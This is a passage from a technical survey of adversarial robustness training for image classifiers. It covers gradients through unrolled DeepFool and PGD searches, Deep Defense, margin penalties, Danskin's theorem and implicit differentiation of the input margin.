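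The weight gradient itself vanishes when P is close to 1, which happens when the search has hardly moved the point. For example, if an attacker starts at x = 3 and lowers tanh(x − b) by gradient descent with a rate of 0.1, the point moves by only 0.01 in ten steps, and the unrolled weight gradient is about −0.02 instead of 1. The sign is wrong because moving the boundary closer steepens the slope at x, so the search moves further and the estimated distance grows while the true distance shrinks. This kind of vanishing is harmful, and rescaling the gradient doesn't correct it.

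Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2023), in *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms*, prove a general version of the harmless case. They keep only the direct effect of the last step when computing the gradient. For Newton-type methods whose Jacobian is zero at a unique solution, the resulting error shrinks to zero in proportion to the remaining distance as the search converges. In the tanh example, the last of four steps alone gives a weight gradient of 1.004, slightly better than the 0.993 from all four.

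For methods that converge more slowly, differentiating only the last step leaves an error that running more steps doesn't remove. If each step multiplies the remaining distance by at most ρ, the error bound of Bolte and colleagues contains a term proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), which is about 0.11 for ρ = 0.1 but 9 for ρ = 0.9. Differentiating the last K steps instead of one replaces ρ with ρᴷ.

DeepFool only partly satisfies the theorem's assumptions when the input has more than one dimension. Its solutions form a whole boundary, and its Jacobian there is a nonzero projection. In the ellipse example, the end point still depends on the starting point with a factor of 0.78 in one direction. Moving the starting point along the boundary changes the end point, although moving it towards the boundary does not, so early steps still contribute to the weight gradient of the end point.

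This affects the size of the perturbation less than its direction. If the perturbation met the boundary at a right angle, sideways movement of the end point would not change the size, to a first approximation. In the ellipse example the angle was about 12 degrees off, so the derivative of the size includes roughly a fifth (the sine of 12 degrees) of any sideways movement.

A tester who attacks a finished defence needs P itself, because P measures how the original input affects the final result. A vanishing P is therefore a problem for the tester even if every step has converged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists vanishing gradients among the ways defences make their gradients useless to attackers.

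### Why the derivative can get worse while the search gets better

The tanh search from x = 1 got closer to the boundary with every step, but the error in its weight gradient grew from 2.8 after one step to 4.5 after two. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect in gradient descent.

A simple case shows the cause. Suppose that a search starts at distance 1 from its solution and that each step multiplies the remaining distance by ρ, so that the distance after k steps is ρᵏ. If the weights affect ρ, the derivative of the remaining distance with respect to ρ is

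k · ρᵏ⁻¹.

The factor k grows while the power shrinks. For ρ = 0.9, their product starts at 1, rises to 3.9 after ten steps, and doesn't fall below 1 again until step 35. By step ten, the search has removed 65% of the distance, so a defender who watches only the distance will think the estimate is improving steadily.

Scieur and colleagues derived exact convergence rates for quadratic functions. Large steps make the search converge fastest, but the derivative gets worse for a long time before it improves. If the largest curvature is 100 times the smallest and the step size is the best one for the search, their bound on the derivative's error in the simplest case rises to about 37 times the initial error after some 50 steps. A step about half as large removes this rise, but the search then needs about twice as many steps.

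*Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* extends the analysis to smooth searches that need not be quadratic, provided that every step brings any two points closer together. The bound on the derivative's error after k steps is

ρᵏ · (initial derivative error) + k · ρᵏ⁻¹ · Γ · (initial distance).

Γ measures how quickly the step's derivatives change from point to point. The second term is smaller when the search converges faster, the step is smoother, or the search starts closer to the solution. It is only an upper bound, so the derivative's error need not always rise.

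This theory covers only part of the problem for adversarial perturbations. DeepFool doesn't always bring nearby points closer together, as the start at 1.2 shows, and the search could end at many points on a decision boundary. But the theory does establish that a gradient can be bad for many steps even when the search is certain to converge.

### Sign steps, ReLUs and sudden changes

Some searches have steps whose derivatives are zero or jump. The sign rule used in projected gradient descent is the most extreme case. The sign function is flat except at zero, so the direct effect C is zero at nearly every point. The Jacobian of the step is the identity, apart from any clipping, so after any number of steps, unrolling still gives a gradient of zero for the perturbed point with respect to the weights. Adversarial training that treats the perturbed input as ordinary data therefore makes the same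 weight update as it would if it unrolled the sign steps.

Scaling the gradient to a fixed length, as the DDN attack does, avoids zero derivatives but introduces a division by ‖g‖. A step of length a along g/‖g‖ has the Jacobian

I + a · (I − g gᵀ/‖g‖²) · H/‖g‖.

A defender who differentiates through this step meets a large factor if the gradient is small compared with the curvature.

A ReLU network's scores are linear inside each region, so their curvature H is zero almost everywhere. The cross-entropy loss still has curvature, which comes from the softmax. But a plain gradient step on the logit margin has the identity as its Jacobian, and a DeepFool step has the projection. A product of projections can't explode, and a few of them remove only a few of an image's thousands of directions. However, these derivatives leave out the abrupt change in g when the point crosses from one region to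 another.

The input gradient g can depend on the weights even when the curvature with respect to the input is zero. In the linear example from the first section, with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), g is w itself, and the distance w·x/‖w‖ has a weight gradient of (0.16, −0.12). A defender who treats the norm of g as a constant gets (0.4, 0.2) instead. A step in that direction mostly lengthens w, which doesn't move the boundary away from x.

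Yan and colleagues tested this difference on a network with two hidden ReLU layers that classifies handwritten digits. The error rate on unperturbed test images was 1.79% without their margin term, 1.46% with the term but with the weight gradient through g blocked, and 0.90% with that gradient kept. Accuracy on unperturbed images is only indirect evidence about robustness, but the result suggests that much of the useful signal passes through g, even when the curvature with respect to the input is zero.

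Early stopping can make the weight gradient change abruptly even when the estimated size of the perturbation hardly changes. Suppose a small change in the weights makes a DeepFool step land just short of the boundary instead of just past it. The search then takes one more tiny step, which adds another Jacobian to the chain of derivatives. This Jacobian removes the part of the earlier derivative that lies along g.

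A change of target class can have a larger effect. When an input is midway between two boundaries, a tiny change in the weights can change which one is closer, which reverses the perturbation's direction. Part of this jump is genuine, because the true nearest boundary point also jumps. A multi-step search adds more jumps, because a different first target leads to different later points and perhaps a perturbation of a different size.

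### Measurements from other unrolled computations

Researchers have measured these effects more thoroughly in other fields than in adversarial robustness. For recurrent networks, Pascanu and colleagues show that the long products must vanish if the recurrent weight matrix stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function. This threshold is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. Exceeding it makes an explosion possible but does not guarantee one.

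*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) links the long products to Lyapunov exponents, which measure the average logarithmic rate at which nearby states separate or come together. Gradients explode when the exponent is positive and vanish when it is negative. In the tanh example, the cycle at ±1.089 has an exponent of about 1.24, the logarithm of 3.5. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients inevitably diverge when a recurrent network's states settle into chaotic motion, whichever popular design the network uses. A search that settles on the boundary is not chaotic, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

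In *Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues measured the Jacobians in a simulation of a four-legged robot. They compared a randomly initialised control network with a copy whose weights were 100 times smaller. With the original weights, many eigenvalues of the step's Jacobian were larger than 1, and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. With the smaller weights, the largest eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient hardly grew.

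Another of their experiments is closer to a search for a perturbation. They packed disks into a box by minimising an energy and differentiated the final energy with respect to the size of the smaller disks. Earlier work had done this successfully from starting positions close to a stable packing. From random starting positions, small changes led to very different packings, and the variance of the gradient grew quickly with the number of steps.

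The 2018 work on learned optimisers contains a similar case with one variable. The loss had two minima. With little momentum, the search stopped in the first minimum, with more it reached the second, and with still more it swung between them before settling. As the number of steps grew, the final loss became an almost discontinuous function of the momentum, with extremely large gradients at the transitions. The work also describes a small network trained for 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, where the runs began alike but ended with very different weights.

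### Remedies and their costs

Clipping, which shortens gradients above a threshold length, is the easiest remedy. Pascanu and colleagues found that training was not very sensitive to the choice of threshold. Yan and colleagues use a threshold of 10. Clipping limits the damage from one update, but it keeps the gradient's direction, which may be wrong. In the tanh example, clipping −43 to length 1 gives −1, while the correct value is 1. If a defender clips the average gradient of a batch, one example with an exploding gradient can also determine the direction for all the others.

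Clipping has helped in some experiments and failed in others. Pascanu and colleagues tested a recurrent network that had to remember the order of two symbols, and found that clipping raised the success rate on short sequences. On sequences longer than 20 steps, training failed with or without clipping because the gradients vanished. Adding a penalty that kept the backpropagated gradient at a roughly constant size gave a 100% success rate on sequences of up to 200 steps. *Gradients are Not All You Need* reports that no combination of learning rate and clipping strength worked in the robot simulation.

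A programmer can also clip the gradient inside the chain, after each step. *FlashRNN* (2024), a software library for recurrent networks, does this, which adds noise to the gradient. The library can also set the recurrent part of the gradient to zero, which speeds up training but usually gives a worse result.

Truncation differentiates only some of the steps, and for a converging search it is best to skip differentiating the early ones. Running the search for T steps before differentiation begins multiplies the harmful second term in the bound above by ρᵀ, which is 0.12 for ρ = 0.9 and T = 20. The saved computation can also be used to run more search steps. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* gives an example in which differentiating a step takes three times as much computation as running it. The computation needed to run and differentiate 500 steps is then enough to run 800 steps and differentiate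 the last 400.

Starting the search near its solution has a similar effect. In bilevel optimisation, where an outer problem depends on the solution of an inner one, practitioners often start each inner search from the previous solution. A defender could likewise start from the perturbation found for the same image earlier in training, but would have to store one perturbation per image.

Truncation is much less reliable when early steps have lasting effects. Metz and colleagues trained the learning rate of a standard optimiser by cutting a run of 10,000 steps into short windows and differentiating within each one. The learning rate started near its best value, but training with very short windows moved it away from that value. The sum of the truncated gradients was negatively correlated with the true gradient. *Unbiasing Truncated Backpropagation Through Time* (2017) also warns that the truncated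 gradient can be far from the true one even with long windows, which can make training diverge. In the robot simulation, the robot learned to walk only with a narrow range of window lengths. With short windows it learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet, and with long ones training failed completely.

These failures suggest that truncating is risky before a perturbation search has converged. In the tanh example, after two steps from 1.2, the last step alone gives a weight gradient of 10.8, which is better than −43 but still far from 1.

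Taking fewer steps shortens the product but also ends the search sooner. It doesn't help if the first step is the bad one. For example, a single tanh step from x = 1 overestimates the distance by 81% and gives a weight gradient of 3.8. Fewer steps help when the first few already come close to the boundary and the rest add little accuracy.

Reducing the curvature addresses the cause more directly. The logit margin removes the curvature that the softmax adds. Smooth activation functions can replace the sharp corner of a ReLU with a gradual bend, so the derivative includes changes in slope that it would otherwise leave out. Softplus, a common smooth substitute, has a curvature of at most β/4, where β sets how sharp the bend is. A smaller β lowers this limit but makes the function less like a ReLU. Smoothness alone is not enough, since tanh is smooth and its levelling off caused the explosion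 in the example.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, show how much such design choices can matter. They differentiated through the whole training of a network to improve its training data and settings. With standard training, the gradients were often infinite. Wider networks, a different position for the normalisation layers, and a scaled-down final output made the result of training change more smoothly with the data and settings, and the smoothest versions still had near-optimal accuracy. They did not test activation functions in this comparison, and training a network differs from searching for a perturbation, so these changes might not be the best ones for a defender.

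A defender could also avoid differentiating the steps by changing the weights slightly at random and observing how the estimate changes. *Gradients are Not All You Need* recommends such black-box methods when the true gradients explode, because the variance of these methods stays bounded if the estimate does. They become less efficient as the number of weights grows, so they are a poor choice for training a whole image classifier.

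Ordinary backpropagation through N unrolled steps stores about N times as much as backpropagation through one. Each DeepFool step needs a lot of memory because it already contains a backward pass to compute g, and the program must keep the intermediate results of that pass as well. Black-box methods also avoid the memory use of unrolling, and truncation or fewer steps reduce it. Clipping the final gradient or using smoother functions does not change it.

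Checkpointing reduces storage by keeping only some of the points and recomputing the others when they are needed for the derivative. For N steps, it can cut the memory from N times that of one step to about √N times. Engstrom and colleagues reduce it further by repeatedly dividing the run into segments and saving only the start of each. With ten segments at every level, 1,000 steps require about 30 stored states, and the whole computation runs about four times. Storing everything is usually feasible for the six steps that Yan and colleagues allow, but an attack with thousands of steps would need one of these schemes. Checkpointing computes the same derivative as full storage, so it doesn't make a vanishing or exploding gradient any more useful.

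## Training a classifier on the unrolled estimate

Deep Defense, the method in *Deep Defense*, unrolls DeepFool during training to get the weight gradient of each perturbation's size.

### DeepFool as a recursive network

Each DeepFool step uses the score f and its input gradient g, so the weight gradient of the step includes the derivative of g with respect to the weights. To obtain that derivative, Deep Defense writes the calculation of g as a second network. Take a classifier with one hidden layer of ReLUs and the score

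f(x) = w₁ · max(W₀ᵀx + b₀, 0) + b₁.

The classifier's input gradient is W₀ times a copy of w₁ in which the entries for inactive units (those whose output is zero) are set to zero. The second network computes this product by going through the classifier's layers in reverse order, using the same weights and the same record of which units are active.

The classifier, its reverse and a rescaling step form one module, which takes an image and returns a DeepFool move. Adding the move to the image gives the input for the next copy of the module. All the copies share the classifier's weights, as in a recurrent network.

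Building the reverse network by hand is error-prone. Many image classifiers contain pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. When windows overlap, two of them can select the same value, and backpropagation must add their gradients. The reverse pooling layers in many libraries kept only one. This error could accumulate from layer to layer until the perturbation was very different from DeepFool's, so the researchers released a corrected layer. Libraries such as PyTorch can also differentiate g automatically.

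### Why the penalty is exponential

Let t be the l2 size of an image's perturbation divided by the l2 norm of the image. Deep Defense adds two sums to the ordinary classification loss:

λ · Σ exp(−c·t) over correctly classified images, and
λ · Σ exp(d·t) over misclassified images.

The constants λ, c and d are positive. Training lowers the first sum by making the perturbations of correctly classified images larger. For a misclassified image, DeepFool looks for a small change that makes the network classify it correctly, and training lowers the second sum by making that change smaller. Both effects move the boundary in favour of the true class. Both exponentials equal 1 when t is zero, so the penalty doesn't jump when an image crosses the boundary.

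A linear penalty, −t, would reward extra distance equally for every image. Suppose an update raises t from 0.20 to 0.25 for one image and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.01 for another. The linear penalty falls by 0.04, even though the second image, which was already the more vulnerable, has become more so. With c = 25, the value in most of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, the exponential penalty rises, because the first image's term falls only from 0.007 to 0.002 while the second's rises from 0.61 to 0.78.

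*Deep Defense* reports that some extremely robust images dominated the linear penalty, which made it hard to balance robustness and accuracy. In their 2019 extension of the method, Yan and colleagues compared penalties on a digit classifier with two hidden layers. Its error rate was 1.79% without a penalty, 2.26% with a linear one and 0.94% with an exponential one.

They also demonstrate the problem on a linear classifier with two classes of points in the plane. One class forms a thin vertical strip at x = −1, with heights from −4 to 2, and the other forms a strip at x = 1, with heights from −2 to 4. The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between the strips. The linear penalty gave a boundary roughly perpendicular to the line between the two class centres, because distant points influence the boundary as much as near ones. An exactly perpendicular boundary through the midpoint between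 the centres misclassifies a sixth of the points.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, later chose almost the same exponential for a different training method. They argue that any penalty that decreases and flattens out with distance favours vulnerable images when an update can't help every image at once. Such conflicts are common. In their CIFAR-10 networks, one update of ordinary adversarial training moved the boundary closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images that were already within 8/255 of it in the l-infinity norm.

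### What Deep Defense achieved

Deep Defense starts from a trained network and continues its training with the penalty. This took 50 more passes through the training data for the CIFAR-10 networks, and on ImageNet ten for AlexNet and one for ResNet-18. The table gives each network's accuracy on unperturbed images and its average t under DeepFool, before and after the extra training.

| Network | Accuracy | Average t |
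|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.31% → 98.65% | 0.111 → 0.225 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.02% → 99.34% | 0.205 → 0.284 |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 79.74% → 81.70% | 0.0259 → 0.0532 |
| Network-in-network, CIFAR-10 | 89.64% → 89.96% | 0.0420 → 0.0558 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.91% → 57.11% | 0.00298 → 0.00454 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.64% → 69.66% | 0.00163 → 0.00243 |

The perturbations grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, and accuracy rose slightly on every network. A gain in accuracy is unusual for a defence, since adversarial training often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The researchers attribute the gain to a larger input margin, which they say reduces overfitting. The perturbations are still small on ImageNet, where changing an image by about 0.25% of its norm was enough, on average, to fool the improved ResNet-18.

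The balance between accuracy and robustness depends on c. In tests on LeNet, a larger c gave better accuracy and less robustness, while a very small c did the opposite.

### Penalising only the smallest margins

Yan and colleagues call their extension adversarial margin maximization. It is meant mainly to improve accuracy on new, unperturbed images, and it uses the absolute size of the perturbation instead of t. They allow at most six DeepFool steps and clip gradients to a length of 10.

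In each batch, a correctly classified image counts towards the penalty only if its perturbation is the smallest for its class and also among the smallest fifth of the batch. The penalty focuses on small perturbations because a theoretical bound on errors on new images depends on the smallest margin in the training set. Penalising only the smallest margin in the whole training set would fit the theory better, but most images would contribute no gradient, and training took much longer in practice.

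This selection matters much less than the shape of the penalty. With an exponential penalty, it lowered the digit classifier's error rate only from 0.94% to 0.90%. With a linear penalty, the drop was larger, from 2.26% to 1.28%, presumably because nothing else directed training towards the vulnerable images.

Selecting the smallest margins may be a mistake when the aim is robustness. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives evidence that ordinary training already increases the minimum margin at the expense of the average margin, which makes networks easier to attack. Yan and colleagues themselves suggest averaging over all images for robustness.

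On ImageNet, the extension lowered a ResNet-50's error rate from 23.85% to 23.54% and raised the average DeepFool distance from 0.82 to 1.74. Each pass through the training data took 6 to 14 times as long as in ordinary training, and the method needed 2 to 4 times as much GPU memory.

### What the gradient through g contributes

As the previous section noted, Yan and colleagues' penalty works much less well if training treats g as a constant. For an image with a positive score, one DeepFool step has the size s = f / ‖g‖. Its derivative with respect to a weight θ has two parts:

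∂s/∂θ = (∂f/∂θ) / ‖g‖ − f · (g · ∂g/∂θ) / ‖g‖³.

The first part measures how the weight changes the score, and the second part measures how it changes the slope. Blocking the gradient through g removes the second part, so training adjusts the weight to raise the score as if the slope were fixed.

In Yan and colleagues' experiment, blocking the gradient through g raised the digit classifier's error rate from 0.90% to 1.46%. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations of at most 0.06 percentage points, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The gradient through g accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement over training without a penalty. Yan and colleagues also trained a classifier with Elsayed and others' one-step penalty, which blocks the same gradient, and its error rate was higher than 1.46%.

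The deleted part is proportional to f at the point where the step begins, so it is smaller for steps that start closer to the boundary. In the earlier linear example, a single blocked step gave the weight gradient (0.4, 0.2) instead of the correct (0.16, −0.12). If the search then takes another step from the boundary point (0.8, −0.6), where f is zero, the blocked gradient of the total size becomes that point divided by 5, the norm of w, which is exactly (0.16, −0.12).

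DeepFool normally stops before taking such a step. With an undefended LeNet on MNIST, it needed at most three steps for every image, so its last step may often start well away from the boundary. This could be why blocking the gradient did so much damage in the experiment.

An advantage of blocking is that the product of the steps' Jacobians can't explode, because only the projection remains in each one. In the tanh example from the previous section, the full weight gradient was −43 after two steps from 1.2, while the blocked gradient has the correct value, 1, after every step. The gradient through g therefore causes the whole error in that example, although it is essential in the linear one. Yan and colleagues tested only a ReLU network, so we can't tell from their result which effect would be stronger in a network with strongly curved scores.

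### A critic that judges the perturbed image

Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, differentiate through a multi-step attack for another purpose, which is to make perturbed images that fool the classifier look like genuine images of the wrong class. For example, a perturbation that makes the classifier mistake a 7 for a 1 should remove the top stroke.

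The method uses the design of a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. Here, the attack on the classifier produces the images, and the second network, the critic, learns to distinguish them from real images of the target class. The classifier learns both to give correct answers and to make the attack produce images that the critic classifies as real. The critic is needed only during training.

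Each step of the attack applies the linear formula to the logarithm of the target class's probability p. It moves along the gradient of log p by a distance of

(log C − log p) / ‖gradient of log p‖,

where C is the confidence the attack should reach. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the image may still look like its original class. This attack continues until the classifier is as confident as it usually is on real images, or until it has taken five steps. Matyasko and Chau use log p instead of p because the softmax saturates and makes the gradient of p very small.

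The decision to stop is a yes-or-no function, whose derivative is zero or undefined. During backpropagation, the derivative of a smooth sigmoid replaces it, which gives a biased but low-variance estimate of the gradient. A further constraint, meant to stabilise the attack, is that attacking an image towards another class and then back towards its original class should return roughly the original image.

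This design is probably harder to differentiate through than Deep Defense, because the critic's output depends on the whole perturbed image and not only on the size of the perturbation. Moving the end point of the perturbation sideways hardly changes its size but does change the image, so an error in the derivative of the direction fully affects training.

On a fully connected MNIST network, the average relative perturbation under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.124 without a defence, 0.210 with one-step adversarial training and 0.272 with the critic. On LeNet, the figures were 0.148, 0.191 and 0.278. The critic raised LeNet's error rate on unperturbed digits from 0.64% to 0.93%, but lowered the fully connected network's from 1.46% to 1.18%.

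Matyasko and Chau then perturbed digits with their own attack and asked human annotators to label them. For the fully connected network trained with the critic, the annotators chose the attack's target class for 88% of the images, compared with 0.6% for the undefended network. Most of the classifier's remaining errors were therefore on images that people also read as the wrong digit.

They attribute much of the gain in robustness to backpropagating through the attack, which lets the classifier's training updates account for how the attack will change. Ordinary adversarial training has neither this gradient nor a critic, and their comparison doesn't include a critic with the gradient through the attack blocked, so the results don't separate the two effects. All the experiments were on MNIST.

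### Evidence of instability

There is little direct evidence that gradients explode or vanish in this kind of training. Yan and colleagues don't report how the size of the gradient changed with the number of steps, and neither do Matyasko and Chau or *Deep Defense*.

Yan and colleagues clip "to avoid abnormally large gradients", which they say could pull training away from the classification loss. They also call clipping a widespread practice, so their use of it doesn't show that training failed without it. The limit of six steps is weak evidence too, because six steps were enough to fool the networks on nearly all training images. Matyasko and Chau explain why they chose log p and the return constraint, but they don't measure what happens without them.

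Papers on related methods do report unstable gradients. Ding and colleagues found the gradient of the logit margin unstable in practice, because it jumps when a different rival class gets the highest score. They solved this by replacing the maximum over rival classes with a smooth approximation. Their method differentiates only at the end of the search, so unrolling did not cause the problem, but an unrolled search that uses the logit margin could have the same jumps. Athalye and colleagues state that differentiating through an optimisation loop often gives exploding or vanishing gradients. They were discussing defences that run the loop on each input at test time, where the relevant derivative is the gradient with respect to the input.

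Measurements suggest that unrolling a few steps is fairly stable. Over five runs, the digit classifier's error rate varied less with the full method (a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points) than without any penalty (0.06). The method also lowered the error rate on all six network designs that Yan and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. These experiments used ReLU networks and short searches, which are favourable conditions, so they provide little evidence about smooth networks or searches with hundreds of steps.

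The exponential penalty may also protect training from exploding gradients. In DeepFool, an exploding derivative tends to come with a very long step, which makes the estimated size very large. After three steps, the tanh search from 1.2 has a derivative of about −46,000 and estimates a distance of 518. With c = 2, the value for the digit classifier in the 2019 experiments, the penalty multiplies this derivative by 2·exp(−1,036), which a computer rounds to zero. For a misclassified image, the exponent is positive, so the same estimate would make the penalty overflow. Misclassified images are therefore the most likely cause if gradients explode in this design, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

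### Robustness against stronger attacks

The main experiments in *Deep Defense* use DeepFool and the fast gradient sign method, and its supplement adds the Carlini–Wagner attack and projected gradient descent. On the CIFAR-10 ConvNet, the average l2 perturbation doubled under DeepFool, from 0.18 to 0.36, but rose only from 0.29 to 0.47 under Carlini–Wagner. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the attack used in training. Carlini–Wagner was the weaker attack here, since its perturbations were larger than DeepFool's.

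The extra training raised the ConvNet's accuracy against projected gradient descent from 21.34% to 45.05% at an l-infinity limit of 0.01. But that limit is less than a third of the 8/255 that CIFAR-10 evaluations commonly use.

The comparison also favours Deep Defense because the adversarial training it was compared with was weak. One version used a fixed set of DeepFool examples generated in advance, and the other used the fast gradient sign method. Neither used the multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had made standard. In tests by Brendel and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a median l2 perturbation of 0.72 under the strongest attack. Deep Defense's two CIFAR-10 networks averaged 0.36 and 0.40 under DeepFool, which usually overestimates the distance. The networks are different, and one figure is a median while the others are means, but the gap is large and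 is in the norm for which Deep Defense was meant to improve robustness.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested a Deep Defense network on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% under an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, while a network trained against projected gradient descent kept 48.3%.

This result has two weaknesses. Deep Defense was designed for the l2 norm, and the benchmark may have used the wrong weights. Dong and colleagues measured 79.7% accuracy on unperturbed images, which matches the ConvNet's accuracy before Deep Defense training (79.74%), not after it (81.70%). But the right weights would probably not have done much better. In the supplement's test, the defended network misclassified 55% of images at a limit of 0.01, so it would probably classify few images correctly at three times that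 limit.

Ding and colleagues concluded that methods based on linear approximations of the boundary, including the 2019 extension, had not achieved strong robustness. They blamed the methods' reliance on local information, which can give inaccurate margins, but they did not test the extension themselves. Yan and colleagues point out that the networks Ding's team trained for robustness were less accurate on unperturbed images, reaching at most 89.4%, compared with about 95.8% for ordinary training. The case for training on the unrolled estimate is thus much stronger for accuracy on unperturbed images than for robustness.

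## Differentiating only at the boundary point

The long products of Jacobians arise only when the defender differentiates through the search. A defender can therefore run the search for hundreds of steps, keep only the final point, and compute the gradient with respect to the weights there. Whether that gradient is correct depends on the defender's objective, which may be to reduce the worst loss within a fixed distance of the image or to increase the image's distance to the decision boundary.

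### The worst loss within a fixed distance

Ordinary adversarial training tries to lower the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation in a fixed ball can cause. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, justifies holding the worst perturbation constant while computing the weight gradient. The version that Mądry and colleagues use requires the set of allowed perturbations to be compact (a ball that includes its surface qualifies), the loss to be differentiable in the weights for every allowed perturbation, and its weight gradient to vary continuously with both the weights and the perturbation. If exactly one perturbation is the worst, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the weight gradient of the loss at that perturbation.

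The linear example confirms this. With w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the score is 10, and the lowest score within an l2 distance of 1 is w·x − ‖w‖ = 5, at the point (1.4, 0.2). If the defender treats that point as a constant, the gradient of its score with respect to w is (1.4, 0.2). Differentiating w·x − ‖w‖ in full gives (2, 1) − (0.6, 0.8), the same vector. The worst perturbation changes direction when w does, but a small change in its direction doesn't affect the score to first order, so the gradient is still correct when the defender ignores that change.

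Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, use the same closed form to show how effective the held-constant gradient can be. They study logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate with a margin of at most γ, and train against perturbations of size α < γ. Gradient descent on the perturbed inputs reaches a margin of α in a number of updates polynomial in 1/(γ − α), while gradient descent on the original inputs may need exponentially many.

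Deep networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some weights, though Mądry and colleagues argue that these have measure zero and that training will never reach them. Their attack may also return a local maximum instead of the worst point. They argue that the theorem still holds for a smaller region in which the local maximum is the worst point, so the update at least lowers the loss at that perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that the training works well in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case in which the gradient at a wrongly chosen point is zero and training stops. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of the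 theorem for approximate maximisers, which are closer to what an attack can find.

### When several perturbations tie

Mądry and colleagues also drew the stronger conclusion that, if several perturbations tie for the worst, a small update against the weight gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false, because the update can raise the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

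The original proof shows that moving the weights along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concludes that moving them the opposite way lowers it. But when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, both directions can raise it. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gives a minimal counterexample, the loss w·δ with a single weight w and δ between −1 and 1. At w = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so they all tie. The gradient with respect to w at δ = 1 is 1, so gradient descent lowers w. This makes δ = −1 the worst perturbation and raises the worst-case loss.

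In that example w = 0 is already the best weight, so no update could have helped. With two weights, a defender can miss an update that would help. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3). An update of −0.1 · (1, 3) lowers the loss at the first perturbation by 1 and raises it at the second by 0.8, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.8. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and an update of −0.1 · (1, 0) lowers both losses by 0.1.

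When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, Danskin's theorem gives every weighted average of their gradients. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states this version for losses that are convex in the weights. Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, is to use the best of these averages. In practice, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the defender collects a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input, computes the weight gradient at each, and solves a small optimisation problem to find the combination that gives the steepest descent.

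Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near ties seem to be common. Cevher reports that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses. With a near tie, an update can still raise the worst-case loss if it is large enough. If the second perturbation's loss in the example had started 0.5 below the first's, the update against (1, 3) would still have raised the worst-case loss by 0.3, but an update a tenth as large would have lowered it.

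On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method increased robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary training with projected gradient descent still gave better results for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch), which they say current theory can't explain. The flaw in the proof is real, but it hasn't been shown to be what limits adversarial training.

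Cevher raises a different objection, that attacks often maximise the wrong quantity. If the first of three classes is correct, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give a cross-entropy of 1.08 and a right answer, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 give a cross-entropy of only 0.80 and a wrong answer. Maximising cross-entropy therefore favours the first outcome, even though the attack has failed. Cevher's alternative maximises the logit margin of each rival class separately, picks the most successful perturbation, and trains the network on the cross-entropy at that point. This training also differentiates only at the end point, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies it, because the attack and the training use different functions.

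### The gradient of the input margin

Danskin's theorem does not apply to the input margin, as Ding and colleagues point out in a footnote. The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be the same for all weights, but the margin is a minimum over perturbations that reach the boundary, and the boundary moves with the weights. Applying the theorem anyway would give a gradient of zero, because the search minimises the perturbation's size, and the formula for that size contains no weights.

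Implicit differentiation solves the problem. It finds how a solution changes from the equations that the solution satisfies, without differentiating the steps that found it. Let m be the logit margin, θ the weights, x̂ the boundary point nearest to x, and R its l2 distance from x. The point x̂ stays on the boundary when the weights change slightly, so m remains zero there, and the effects of moving x̂ and of changing θ must cancel:

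∇ₓm · dx̂ + ∇_θm · dθ = 0.

Because x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the line from x meets the boundary at a right angle. The logit margin falls along this line, so the line's direction is −∇ₓm / ‖∇ₓm‖. Only the movement of x̂ in that direction changes the distance:

dR = −∇ₓm · dx̂ / ‖∇ₓm‖.

Substituting the first equation into the second removes dx̂ and leaves

∇_θR = ∇_θm / ‖∇ₓm‖, with both gradients taken at x̂.

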